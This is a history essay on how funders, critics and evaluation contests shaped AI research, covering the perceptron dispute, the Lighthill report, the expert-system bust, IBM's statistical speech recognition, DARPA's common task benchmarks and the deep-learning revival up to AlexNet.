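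David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970 that people also cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. That is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but it is little help to an engineer who needs the dots counted. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated a temporary step as the final design. He was right about this, but he could only promise that multilayer networks would do better, because his side still could not train them reliably.

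Many people in AI nevertheless came to believe that the book had shown neural networks in general to be a dead end. Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) argues that this "official" reading owed less to the theorems than to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own authorities and its own way of allocating resources. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert largely accepted that readers had gone too far. He wrote that more than half of the book reported things perceptrons could do, and blamed a scientific culture that preferred universal verdicts. By then neural networks were back in favour, so he had a reason to play down his part in their decline. Minsky had been less modest in 1981, when he said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it "put a stop to those".

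### Money, computers and textbooks

The book came too late to have caused most of the decline. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University, one of the three main American teams, gave up on neural networks in about 1965. Widrow told Olazaran that they had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train multilayer networks, while the same mathematics worked well in antennas that tuned out interference. The team at the Stanford Research Institute ran short of money and ideas at about the same time. It hired one of Minsky's students to teach it LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI, and proposed to build a robot called Shakey that would plan its movements using a symbolic model of its surroundings. Charles Rosen, who led the bid, took 18 months to two years to win the funding, partly because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

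The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided about 75 per cent of all American money for AI in the ten years from 1964, according to an estimate by the sociologist James Fleck. It preferred to support a few centres heavily, mainly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, where the leading figures were Minsky, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes the government funding of this period as huge grants with little oversight. Under this arrangement, a few grant-holders' opinions about which ideas were promising could in effect set national research policy.

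The grants also paid for computers, which few others could afford. The Stanford Research Institute team had no computer to simulate its networks on until 1964, late in the project. Rosenblatt depended mainly on the Office of Naval Research, which gave grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared. An amendment to the 1970 defence budget then required military research to have direct military relevance, and Rosenblatt lost most of his remaining funding. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

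Meanwhile, symbolic researchers were deciding what newcomers would read. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought* (1963), the most important early collection of AI papers, on the grounds that progress in that area was "barely discernible". Ten years later the organisers of the international AI conference decided not to accept papers on pattern recognition, and by the 1980s neural networks had vanished from the textbooks. In 1976 Newell and Simon counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their view that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols, although symbolic researchers had helped cause that absence.

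Olazaran goes too far in following a school of sociology which holds that the winner's technical superiority results from how a controversy ends and so cannot explain that ending. This rules out the simplest explanation, that researchers left because their networks did not work well enough, even though his own interviews support it. Three capable teams ran into the same obstacle, and none got past it. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt while at the naval office, thought a bigger machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. The obstacle probably explains most of the departures in the mid-1960s. Money, computers and textbooks better explain why so few people came back before 1986, when a method for training hidden layers became widely known.

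### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the decisive critic came from outside AI. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing it to buy them an American computer. Its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He warned that his report was a "highly personal view" to help other lay people prepare for the specialist reports. The Council published it with replies from researchers in 1973, and the volume became known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

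Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to study the nervous system, including models of neural networks. He thought both had clear aims and had made some respectable progress, but that A had more in common with engineering, and C with biology, than they had with each other. Category B, which he called both "bridge" and "building robots", was supposed to join them. He found its progress even more disappointing than theirs and its funding hard to justify. This threatened the whole field, because on his account only category B made AI a single subject.

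Lighthill's best-known technical objection was combinatorial explosion. The number of possible sequences of actions multiplies with every step, as it did in Bellman's planning problems, so a program that can handle a few toy blocks may be useless in a real kitchen. McCarthy answered that AI researchers had recognised this problem from the beginning, which was true but did not solve it. He also observed in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors he had consulted but referred to none of their papers.

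The report did great damage to AI research in Britain. The overview that accompanies the archived report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the funding body, which lasted for almost a decade. Some research continued, notably at Edinburgh and Sussex, but Britain did not attempt another major programme until 1982. By then Japan had announced a ten-year, $850 million computing project with a large role for AI, and the British and American governments, unwilling to leave the field to a competitor, each responded with a programme of their own.

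Lighthill and the American critics of the perceptron had criticized different approaches to AI. Lighthill was hard on robots and language programs, which were central to symbolic AI, but relatively kind to neural networks as long as they helped to explain the brain. An approach that was discredited in one country could therefore still be respected in another.

American funders also became stricter in the 1970s. They cut robotics research, including Shakey, and had already lost patience with machine translation. Historians often call these years the first "AI winter", but Haigh found no sign that the AI community shrank. The main American computing society's AI group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership measures interest rather than funded research, so the largest laboratories may have lost money while interest in AI kept growing.

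### The expert-system boom

Many of those people found work in the 1980s, when companies began to buy expert systems. One of the first commercial successes was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which components a customer's computer needed. By one estimate it saved the company $40 million in six years. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than a billion dollars on AI, mostly on in-house departments. Roger Schank and John McDermott, who remembered the cuts of the 1970s, warned in 1984 that enthusiasm was out of control and that an AI winter could follow.

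The warning was sound, because expert systems became harder to maintain as they grew. Suppose one rule in a system for configuring computers gives any machine with more than two disk drives a larger power supply, and the manufacturer then introduces a drive that uses half as much electricity. A programmer has to find that rule, rewrite it and check whether other rules depended on it. A system with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs of rules that might conflict. Until someone changes the rule, the program will keep ordering the wrong part, because it cannot learn from complaints. Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they could handle ordinary cases well but make absurd mistakes on unusual ones. By the early 1990s even XCON cost too much to maintain.

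The industry's hardware market collapsed first. Several firms sold expensive computers designed to run LISP, and in 1987 they lost their market because general-purpose workstations, and soon ordinary desktop computers, could run the same programs for less. This made the equipment for expert systems cheaper, but it ruined the firms most closely identified with AI at a time when many of their customers were already finding that the programs did less than they had hoped.

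Koch and Peterson put more of the blame on the researchers. They argue that deep philosophical questions had divided AI into hostile camps, which made little progress and eventually exhausted their funders' patience. The perceptron controversy fits this description. But the camps were just as hostile in the early 1960s, when money was plentiful, so their quarrels alone cannot explain why support fell in the late 1980s.

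Some of the evidence that Haigh collected for Communications of the ACM clearly shows this second winter. Investors stopped backing AI start-ups. Conference attendance fell from 1986 until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for doctoral students and junior researchers, who probably suffered most. However, Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left for other branches of computer science in large numbers. Rule-based programs also remained in use, as "business logic" and in network security, so the technique kept its value longer than the label did.

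### Where the losers went

Neural networks had also survived their own winter under other names and in other departments. Olazaran lists researchers who kept working on them or on related models through the 1970s, including Teuvo Kohonen and Christoph von der Malsburg in Europe, Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, and Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States. Much of this work belonged to psychology or brain research, where researchers didn't need the approval of the leading AI laboratories. Engineers meanwhile used Widrow's training rule in telephone equipment to cancel echoes and help modems send data faster, and Widrow liked to say that even the cheapest modem contained a neural network with a single neuron.

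Minsky and Papert came closer than anyone else in this history to deliberately stopping a line of AI research. They had some influence on the result, though they aimed to protect the field's money and intellectual standards rather than anybody's safety. They also had advantages that a critic cannot count on. Their opponents faced a problem they could not solve, and most US funding for AI research came from one agency that already favoured Minsky and Papert's side. Even so, neural networks came back within twenty years, once researchers elsewhere had found a way to train them.

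These critics also did not decide what would come next. Symbolic AI was well established by the early 1960s, so *Perceptrons* only removed a competitor. Lighthill proposed no new method, and British AI mostly shrank. The companies that gave up on expert systems in the late 1980s wanted software that worked and had no particular wish to replace rules with probabilities. Lakatos's remark that there is no refutation without a better theory also applies to funding. Cutting off an approach frees money and people, but where they go depends on which other approaches are ready.

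## How did statistics replace hand-written rules in speech and language?

Research on translation and speech had its own winter, which began a few years before Lighthill's report. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a polite but pessimistic report on machine translation. Its chairman was John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor. Three years later he wrote a much ruder letter about speech recognition to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America, comparing its appeal to funders to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". Koch and Peterson argue that Pierce largely ended interest in funding computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, except for a last attempt at speech recognition from 1972 to 1975.

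That exception was large. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that ARPA set up a six-year Speech Understanding project in 1971, which funded Carnegie Mellon, the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) and several others. So the real drought in speech research was probably the decade after the project ended.

Pierce also influenced the kind of research that ARPA paid for. In 1952 Bell Labs had built Audrey, which recognised spoken digits by comparing them with stored patterns. Pierce argued that classifying sounds was not enough and that a computer would need knowledge of the language. This argument opened speech recognition to AI researchers, according to *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines* (Green, 2026), a review of a history by the media scholar Xiaochang Li. Most of ARPA's contractors relied on stored patterns and hand-written rules. One exception was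 Dragon, which two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker, based on probabilities. Jelinek thought it clearly the best system in the project, but he was hardly neutral, since he led a rival statistical group at IBM that later hired the Bakers. He may also have misremembered some details, because the sentences he gives as examples from the project concern naval ships and seem to come from a task that BBN devised in the 1980s.

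### Choosing the most probable words

IBM took up speech recognition to sell computers. Its managers worried that machines would soon be powerful enough for anything customers wanted, and somebody suggested that speech would use a lot of computing time. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist at Cornell University, joined the new group in 1972 expecting a summer job, and by the end of the summer he was running the group. By his account, only four of its members knew anything about speech.

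The group treated speech as a message that arrives over a noisy line. The speaker has a string of words $W$ in mind, and the machine receives only a sound $A$. It should choose the words that are most probable given the sound:

$$\hat{W}=\arg\max_W P(W\mid A)=\arg\max_W P(A\mid W)\,P(W)$$

The two expressions pick out the same words because, by Bayes's rule, $P(W\mid A)$ equals $P(A\mid W)P(W)$ divided by $P(A)$, and $P(A)$ is the same for every candidate. The second expression is more useful because engineers can estimate its two factors separately. The acoustic model, $P(A\mid W)$, gives the probability that someone saying $W$ would make the sound $A$. The language model, $P(W)$, gives the probability that someone would say $W$.

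Suppose a naval officer mumbles, and the recogniser has to choose between "list the ships in port" and "list the chips in port". The sound fits "chips" a little better, with a probability of 0.3 against 0.2 (all figures here are invented). But the officer is far more likely to ask about ships, so the language model gives the "ships" sentence a probability of 0.0008 and the "chips" sentence 0.00002. Multiplying the two probabilities for each sentence gives 0.00016 for "ships" and 0.000006 for "chips". The recogniser therefore chooses "ships" by about 27 to 1, without any information about what a ship is.

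IBM's researchers first expected to get $P(W)$ from a grammar. Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to the group, promised to "just make a little grammar" and never did. So they estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it. If "ships in" occurs 200 times in a collection of text and "port" comes next 30 of those times, the estimate is 30/200, or 0.15.

The trouble is that most sequences of three words never turn up. A vocabulary of 5,000 words, which IBM adopted in about 1978, allows 125 billion such sequences, and a text of 100 million words can contain less than 0.1 per cent of them. If the text happened not to include "ships in Galveston", the recogniser would give the phrase a probability of zero and could never transcribe it correctly. To avoid this, the group mixed three estimates:

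$$\hat{P}(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)=\lambda_3 f(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)+\lambda_2 f(w_3\mid w_2)+\lambda_1 f(w_3)$$

Here $f$ is a frequency in the text, and the weights $\lambda$ add up to 1. Suppose "Galveston" never follows "ships in", but it follows "in" 2 per cent of the time and makes up 0.1 per cent of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its probability after "ships in" is $0+0.006+0.0001=0.0061$, which is low, but the phrase can still be chosen.

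The group's acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, which represents a word as a chain of unobserved states that correspond roughly to its successive sounds. At each step the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, with certain probabilities, and produces one of 200 symbols, each standing for a hundredth of a second of sound. Training adjusts the probabilities to fit recordings. To transcribe a sentence, the computer used a version of Bellman's dynamic programming to look for the most likely path through the states.

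In Communications of the ACM, Haigh repeats Jelinek's joke that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. In Jelinek's own, milder account, the linguists on loan to his group returned to their old department, and the group remained "sure" that a grammatical approach would beat its crude word counts. In 1987 the group commissioned a "treebank", a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked, from the University of Lancaster. Jelinek wanted the computer to learn grammar from these examples, and he preferred many annotations by ordinary native speakers to fewer by experts. He disagreed with the rule-writers mostly about how a machine should acquire knowledge of language.

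### Why it happened at IBM

Word counts need a lot of text, and very little text was machine-readable in the 1970s. IBM had some because of a US government antitrust suit against it, which lasted from 1969 to 1982. During the case, the company had a warehouse full of keypunch operators copy witness testimony onto punched cards. Li, in Issues in Science and Technology's *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, puts the result at over 100,000 pages and about 100 million words. That is about 1,000 words a page, a lot for a typed transcript, so the collection may have included other documents or well over 100,000 pages. Li knows of no other collection of comparable size at the time. IBM's researchers also told her that they had more computing power than anyone else.

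By 1984 the group's Tangora system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. It had to train on each speaker's voice, and the speaker had to pause between words. Accounts of its speed conflict. Haigh says a mainframe needed all night to process a sentence, whereas Jelinek says the group had promised its managers essentially real-time performance by that year and delivered it. Both may be true of different stages of the work. Few university laboratories could have afforded the computing in either case.

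Li's book also argues, in a passage Green quotes, that IBM adopted these data-intensive methods before it had enough data for them, because it wanted a market for powerful computers, and that the methods then created a demand for data. This reverses the usual story, in which abundant data came first and the statistical methods followed.

### DARPA's common task method

The agency that had funded the rule-based systems of the 1970s, by now called DARPA, returned to speech research in the mid-1980s, though it considered the subject risky and had only a small budget for it. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a naval officer who managed the programme, with proposing in 1985 that research groups compete to transcribe recordings they had not heard. The group with the most accurate system would win the grant, and every group would have to share its methods. DARPA could then measure what it was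 getting for its money, and the field would gain the "simple, clear, sure knowledge" that Pierce had found missing. This became known as the common task method.

The task was to transcribe questions about the movements and condition of naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. BBN wrote the sentences, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. The National Bureau of Standards gave the competing groups most of the development material and chose other sentences for the tests. The groups ran their systems on the test sentences and compared results at a workshop.

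A contest like this needs a score. Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, sets out the one that DARPA's contractors used. A computer lines up the transcript with the correct sentence and counts the substitutions $S$, the deletions $D$ and the insertions $I$. People now call the total, as a share of the $N$ words in the correct sentence, the word error rate:

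$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "how many ships were in Galveston May third", and the system writes "how many chips were Galveston May the third". It has substituted "chips" for "ships", left out "in" and inserted "the". That makes three errors for eight spoken words, an error rate of 37.5 per cent, although the system got six of the eight right.

The word error rate can exceed 100 per cent, because a system can insert any number of words. Typical figures for the best results in October 1987 were 2.5 per cent substitutions, 1.5 per cent deletions and 2.5 per cent insertions, a total of 6.5 per cent. Without a grammar to limit which words could follow which, typical figures were 78, 1.5 and 75 per cent, a total of 154.5 per cent. For poor systems, the alignment could also mislead. A researcher named Hunt simulated a case in which the true insertion rate was 100 per cent,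 and the software reported 73.2 per cent because it classed as many errors as it could as substitutions. He thought the proportion of correct words was a more reliable measure. The word error rate also ignores meaning, so dropping "not" counts the same as dropping "the". Its great merit was that researchers could agree on the count even if they had different views of language.

Sharing mattered to Sears at least as much as competition. *Speech Recognition* (Baumann, 1986) reports that he called cooperation the essence of the programme at a workshop in February 1986. He expected groups to use whatever worked, whoever had made it. Jelinek, who was there as a guest, warned that the "not-invented-here syndrome" is hard to break. A duty to share separates the common task method from an ordinary bidding contest. If the winner had kept its methods secret, DARPA would have learned which contractor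 to hire, but the other groups would have learned little about how to do better.

### What the first contests compared

In Koch and Peterson's account, Charles Wayne, a programme manager newly arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a rule-based system, and BBN entered one that used a hidden Markov model. To everyone's surprise, BBN won narrowly. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won decisively.

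Documents from the time confirm that there were two entrants, but few of the story's dramatic details. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a March 1987 workshop, shows that Sears was still the programme manager then and that people at the workshop called the first round a dress rehearsal. Wayne probably took over for later rounds.

The two systems did not take the same test. David Pallett, who ran the evaluations at the National Bureau of Standards, writes that BBN used 100 sentences from four people and a "speaker-dependent" system, which trains on the voice of each person it will hear. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon reported results for its system, ANGEL, on 100 different sentences from ten different people. ANGEL had not trained on their voices, which made its task harder. Each group could also use its own scoring software, according to Pallett's *Test Procedures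 for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987). The groups did not always divide sentences into words the same way. For example, "San Diego" counted as one word on the agreed list but two in BBN's output.

Three people visited both groups and read sentences aloud, which was a fairer comparison, but BBN's system adapted to their voices from ten practice sentences and Carnegie Mellon's apparently did not. A narrow win in March 1987 is therefore very little evidence about rules versus statistics. Later rounds were better experiments because the groups shared more of the test. In October both groups had 100 sentences in common and a standard scoring program, and in June 1988 every group used the same 300 sentences.

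The rule-based and statistical approaches also overlapped. Carnegie Mellon's researchers studied pictures of speech sounds to decide which features mattered and wrote more than 150 rules for how pronunciation varies. One rule allowed the "i" in "Columbia" to shrink to a "y" sound. But their system also assigned probabilities to sounds and used classifiers they had built and tested on labelled recordings. On the statistical side, people at BBN wrote the grammar that specified which pairs of words recognisers could accept.

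The test material may have helped systems that learned from examples. BBN had made its 2,800 sentences by filling in about 950 patterns, roughly three sentences per pattern, so many of the test sentences closely resembled ones the groups already had. Pallett acknowledged that some groups had fitted their grammars to the whole set, including the test sentences. BBN was also familiar with the sentences because it had written them, although Carnegie Mellon received the same set.

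The decisive 1988 result that Koch and Peterson describe is also hard to match with the test notes, which give no scores for individual groups. Koch and Peterson's informants included John Makhoul, who had helped to build BBN's entry. By April 1988 Carnegie Mellon had reported results for a new system, SPHINX, which also used hidden Markov models and did not need to train on a new speaker's voice. If SPHINX was Carnegie Mellon's entry in June, that round was largely a contest between statistical systems. BBN's system was strong by then. *Continuous Speech Recognition Results of the BYBLOS System* (Kubala, Chow and colleagues, 1988) reports a word error rate of 1.4 per cent with one of three artificial grammars, after training on 28 minutes of speech from each speaker.

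Statistics won within DARPA's programme, though no single contest settled the matter. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the old test material, lists seven main rounds between March 1987 and September 1992. Its sample output from October 1989 comes from two systems, BBN's and SPHINX, both statistical. Carnegie Mellon, which had entered the rule-based system, changed its method and stayed in the programme. Its continued presence suggests that losing a round did not mean losing one's funding, as Koch and Peterson's description of the prize implies.

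### From speech to translation and grammar

Many linguists could accept statistics in speech recognition because turning sound into words looked like an engineering problem. Li calls this the "alibi of acoustics". IBM gave it up in 1987, when Jelinek's group began to translate French into English with the formula it had used for speech:

$$\hat{E}=\arg\max_E P(F\mid E)\,P(E)$$

Jelinek's group treated each French sentence $F$ as if its writer had been thinking of an English sentence $E$, and tried to recover $E$. They estimated the probabilities this required from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. If "maison" keeps appearing in French sentences whose English versions contain "house", the computer can raise the probability that one translates the other. Nobody in the group spoke French when the work began, so several members took a two-week course.

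They submitted their first results to COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics, in 1988. The anonymous reviewer rejected the paper, claiming that the field had recognised the statistical approach as a mistake by 1950 and adding that "the crude force of computers is not science". Haigh, a historian, estimates that statistical parsing, in which a program uses probabilities to work out a sentence's grammar, had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research by about 1992. Koch and Peterson counted keywords in 90,000 AI papers, but their data start in 1993, too late to capture the change.

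DARPA helped statistical methods spread in two ways. From 1989 to 1994 it held joint workshops for speech and language researchers, who until then had mostly worked apart. It also supported a shared collection of data. In 1987 Jelinek went to see Jack Schwartz, Wayne's superior at DARPA, and argued that the United States needed a large public collection of language data. He thought IBM could not host it because the owners of texts would charge such a rich company too much. Schwartz gave the job to Wayne, and the result was the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. Mitch Marcus led the creation of a large training corpus at the same university, and a committee that IBM's Ezra Black organised agreed on a measure for scoring parsers. Researchers without IBM's archives could now use IBM's methods and compare their results.

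Li argues that statistical systems prevailed less because they were the most effective than because they were "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively". This can't be quite right, since one can count the errors in a transcript without knowing what kind of program produced it. But repeated testing does favour systems that improve automatically with more examples. When DARPA set a new task, a statistical group could retrain its program on the new data, while a rule-based group had to find out what was wrong and write new rules. The tests also didn't measure things that rule-writers valued, such as an explanation of why a sentence has a certain structure.

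### Pearl's route to probability

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, came to probability from within AI, while working on how to reason with uncertain knowledge. Expert systems often attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but calculated it using rules their designers had chosen more or less arbitrarily. The obvious alternative, a table giving the probability of every combination of facts, was impractical because 20 yes-or-no facts would require more than a million entries.

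Pearl's solution was the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each fact to the facts that directly affect it. One then needs to know only how each fact depends on those few. If none of the 20 facts depends directly on more than three others, 160 numbers are enough.

The networks also handle a kind of reasoning that simple rules handle badly. Suppose a car fails to start whenever its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and never otherwise. Each fault is present on 10 per cent of mornings, independently of the other. The car then fails on 19 per cent of mornings, and when it fails, the probability of a flat battery is 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent. If the driver then finds that the tank is empty, that probability falls back to 10 per cent, although nobody has looked at the battery. The rule "if the car does not start, suspect the battery" would still apply, so its author would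 have to anticipate every discovery that ought to weaken it.

Pearl set out the theory in his 1988 book, and Russell has said that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps took up probability within a few years. Russell championed the change himself, and the 1995 textbook he wrote with Norvig gave probabilistic methods special attention. Haigh's history attributes this turn to Pearl's ideas and the books that taught them, rather than to a contest like DARPA's.

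IBM's recognisers and Pearl's networks both use Bayes's rule, but their makers had different aims. In Pearl's networks, experts decide what depends on what, and the system can explain a conclusion by tracing it back to the evidence. IBM's models offered no such explanation, and Pearl later criticised their successors for "just fitting a curve to data". Pearl's success shows that researchers could persuade by argument much of AI to change its methods. But today's language models came from the branch of probability that did best in contests.

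### What DARPA intended

DARPA deliberately changed how researchers in speech and language measured progress. It could do this because money was scarce and few researchers could afford to refuse its evaluations. Mark Liberman, a linguist who worked at Bell Labs, told Koch and Peterson that a colleague had compared the evaluations to being back in first grade.

DARPA funded rules and statistics at the same time, without intending statistics to win, and it was still paying for Carnegie Mellon's rule-based work in 1987. Its programme already included statistical methods before the contests began, since MIT's Lincoln Laboratory presented work on hidden Markov models at the February 1986 workshop. On the test for steering, DARPA steered how progress was measured, and the change of method was a result it had not chosen. It wanted useful technology for the armed forces, and safety was not one of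 its aims.

Jelinek's group at IBM did want statistics to replace hand-written rules. The group taught its methods in Italy in 1980, at MIT in 1983 and in Austria in 1986, and Jelinek personally asked DARPA for the data it needed. His lobbying worked partly because it suited an official who already wanted shared tests. IBM's managers had a different aim, to keep customers buying computers.

Li concludes that the rise of data-driven methods was "neither natural nor inevitable". She is persuasive about the timing, since statistics would probably have taken years longer to reach translation and parsing without IBM's commercial worries, its large collection of testimony and a funder that insisted on scores. But rules might not have survived even then, because the Bakers had built a statistical recogniser at Carnegie Mellon before they joined IBM, and computers were becoming cheaper for everyone.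 A funder that scored systems on explanation as well as accuracy could still have given Pearl's kind of model a better chance in speech and language.

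## How did deep learning take over after 2012?

While statistics was taking over speech and language research, neural networks were making a slower comeback. In 1994, according to Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM, the professor who led the AI group at Manchester University called neural networks the "most recent" of AI's few successes, although Rosenblatt had demonstrated his perceptron, an early neural network, 36 years earlier. Two of the group's seven members worked on neural networks. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook covered them in one of its 27 chapters, and they remained a minority interest until the 2010s.

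### From backpropagation to bank cheques

The comeback began with a way to train hidden units, which Widrow's group had failed to find in the 1960s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described the method, called backpropagation, in Nature. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards, calculating how much a small change in each weight would alter the error.

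Take the smallest possible case. A hidden unit multiplies an input $x$ by a weight $w_1$ to give $h$, and an output unit multiplies $h$ by $w_2$ to give $y$. If the right answer is $t$ and the error is $E=\tfrac12(y-t)^2$, calculus gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2}=(y-t)\,h \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1}=(y-t)\,w_2\,x$$

Suppose $x$ is 1, $w_1$ is 0.5, $w_2$ is 2 and the right answer is 2. The network outputs 1, which is too low. The slope of the error is −2 for $w_1$ and −0.5 for $w_2$, so raising $w_1$ reduces the error four times as fast as raising $w_2$. If training raises each weight by a tenth of the size of its slope, $w_1$ becomes 0.7, $w_2$ becomes 2.05 and the output rises to 1.435. Many such steps bring it close to 2. Real hidden units also pass their total through a smooth curve. Rosenblatt's threshold would not work because a sudden jump from off to on has no useful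 slope.

Researchers at Bell Labs soon applied the method to handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. Law's *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996* describes how the researchers curated thousands of these images over the decade, and how they and the company's spokespeople borrowed the language of brain science to present the systems as capable of perception. After field trials, the manufacturer NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines in 1996.

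Yann LeCun, who worked on the system with Yoshua Bengio, developed the convolutional network, which can recognise a shape in a new position, as the early perceptron could not. It applies the same small set of weights to every part of the image, so what it learns about a pen stroke in one corner also holds in the others. In an image of 20 by 20 points, a 5 by 5 patch fits in 256 positions. With shared weights, the network has only 25 numbers to learn for all of them, whereas 256 separate units, each connected to the whole image, would have 102,400.

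Recognising digits was an unusually favourable problem, with only ten categories and a customer who had plenty of examples. Few other tasks had enough labelled data. Bao, Lu and Li (2026) write in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* that most machine learning researchers considered deep networks computationally impractical and short on theoretical elegance. The computational objection was reasonable at the time, because larger networks took too long to train.

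### What CIFAR's patronage bought

Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 partly because he objected to missile defence. He has said that he also came because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered him a fellowship, which let him pursue his research alongside his teaching. A federal research council also supported him, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024).

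The more important grant came from CIFAR in 2004. According to the institute's *Our Story*, Hinton approached it with the idea. With Bengio, David Fleet and others, he proposed a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which he led for ten years. LeCun joined, as did Andrew Ng, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. In 2005 the programme ran its first summer school, a week in Toronto for 28 students. CIFAR renewed the programme in 2008, before deep learning's great successes.

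These are a funder's recollections of its most successful investment, and Sandusky gives no budget. Similar work went on without CIFAR, which is the best evidence that CIFAR's role was not large. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, which was outside the programme, trained convolutional networks on graphics processors and won a contest in recognising traffic signs in 2011. Somebody would probably have shown within a few years that deep networks worked, even if CIFAR had not funded the research.

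But the grant did help keep a group together. Unlike the perceptron's scattered supporters, Hinton's circle had a programme with its own meetings and, from 2005, a way to train newcomers who might not have found a supervisor interested in the subject at home. When companies later looked for people who could build deep networks, many of the people they found had been through the programme. CIFAR's funding therefore probably influenced who led the revival, and how fast it could grow, more than whether it happened.

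### Speech came first

Deep learning had its first big success in industry in speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton began a summer project at Microsoft to apply neural networks to transcription. According to the journalist Cade Metz, whose account Haigh repeats, a professor and two graduate students needed only months to match a system that the company had worked on for more than ten years. Another of Hinton's students took the approach to Google, which soon put it on Android phones.

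In 2011 the Microsoft researchers Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu reported that a deep network had cut the word error rate on recorded telephone calls from 27.4 per cent to 18.5 per cent. The network replaced only part of the acoustic model; the hidden Markov model and the language model stayed in place. A company could therefore swap one component and compare error rates before and after. DARPA's contractors had used the same measure to compare rule-based systems with statistical ones, and it now helped make the case for neural networks over the older statistical models.

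Because of results like these, dating the whole shift from one contest in 2012 is misleading. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) dates the start of the spectacular results to 2010.

### AlexNet

AlexNet was the result that other researchers found hardest to explain away. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which a program had to identify which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. The main score was the "top-5" error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses was right. AlexNet's error was 15.3 per cent and the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error of 18.2 per cent. Top-5 error is a lenient measure. In a test on images from the 2010 contest, the network's first guess was wrong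 nearly 40 per cent of the time.

Much of AlexNet's design was old. Backpropagation had been public for 26 years, and Bell Labs had used convolutional networks commercially since the 1990s. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network as having five convolutional layers and 60 million adjustable weights. One of its newer features was the type of unit. Earlier networks used a smooth curve to turn a unit's total input into its output, and these curves flatten out when the total is large. On the most common one, the slope at a total of 5 is about 0.007, so hardly any of the error signal gets back past that unit. AlexNet's units output zero for a negative total and the total itself for a positive one, so the slope is 1 for any positive total. Another newer feature, dropout, switched off half the units in some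 layers at random during training so that the network could not rely too heavily on any one of them.

A network of this size needs many examples, and ImageNet supplied 1.3 million labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, had led its creation and paid online workers to check the labels. She wanted better data for object recognition in general, not specifically for neural networks.

The network also needed a great deal of arithmetic, most of it multiplications that do not depend on one another. Graphics processors, developed for video games, can do thousands of these at once. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in less than a week on two gaming cards. In the 1960s ARPA could hold back a line of research by not buying its researchers a computer. By 2012 a graduate student could get the necessary hardware from a shop, although this did not last, because later networks soon needed more than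 two cards.

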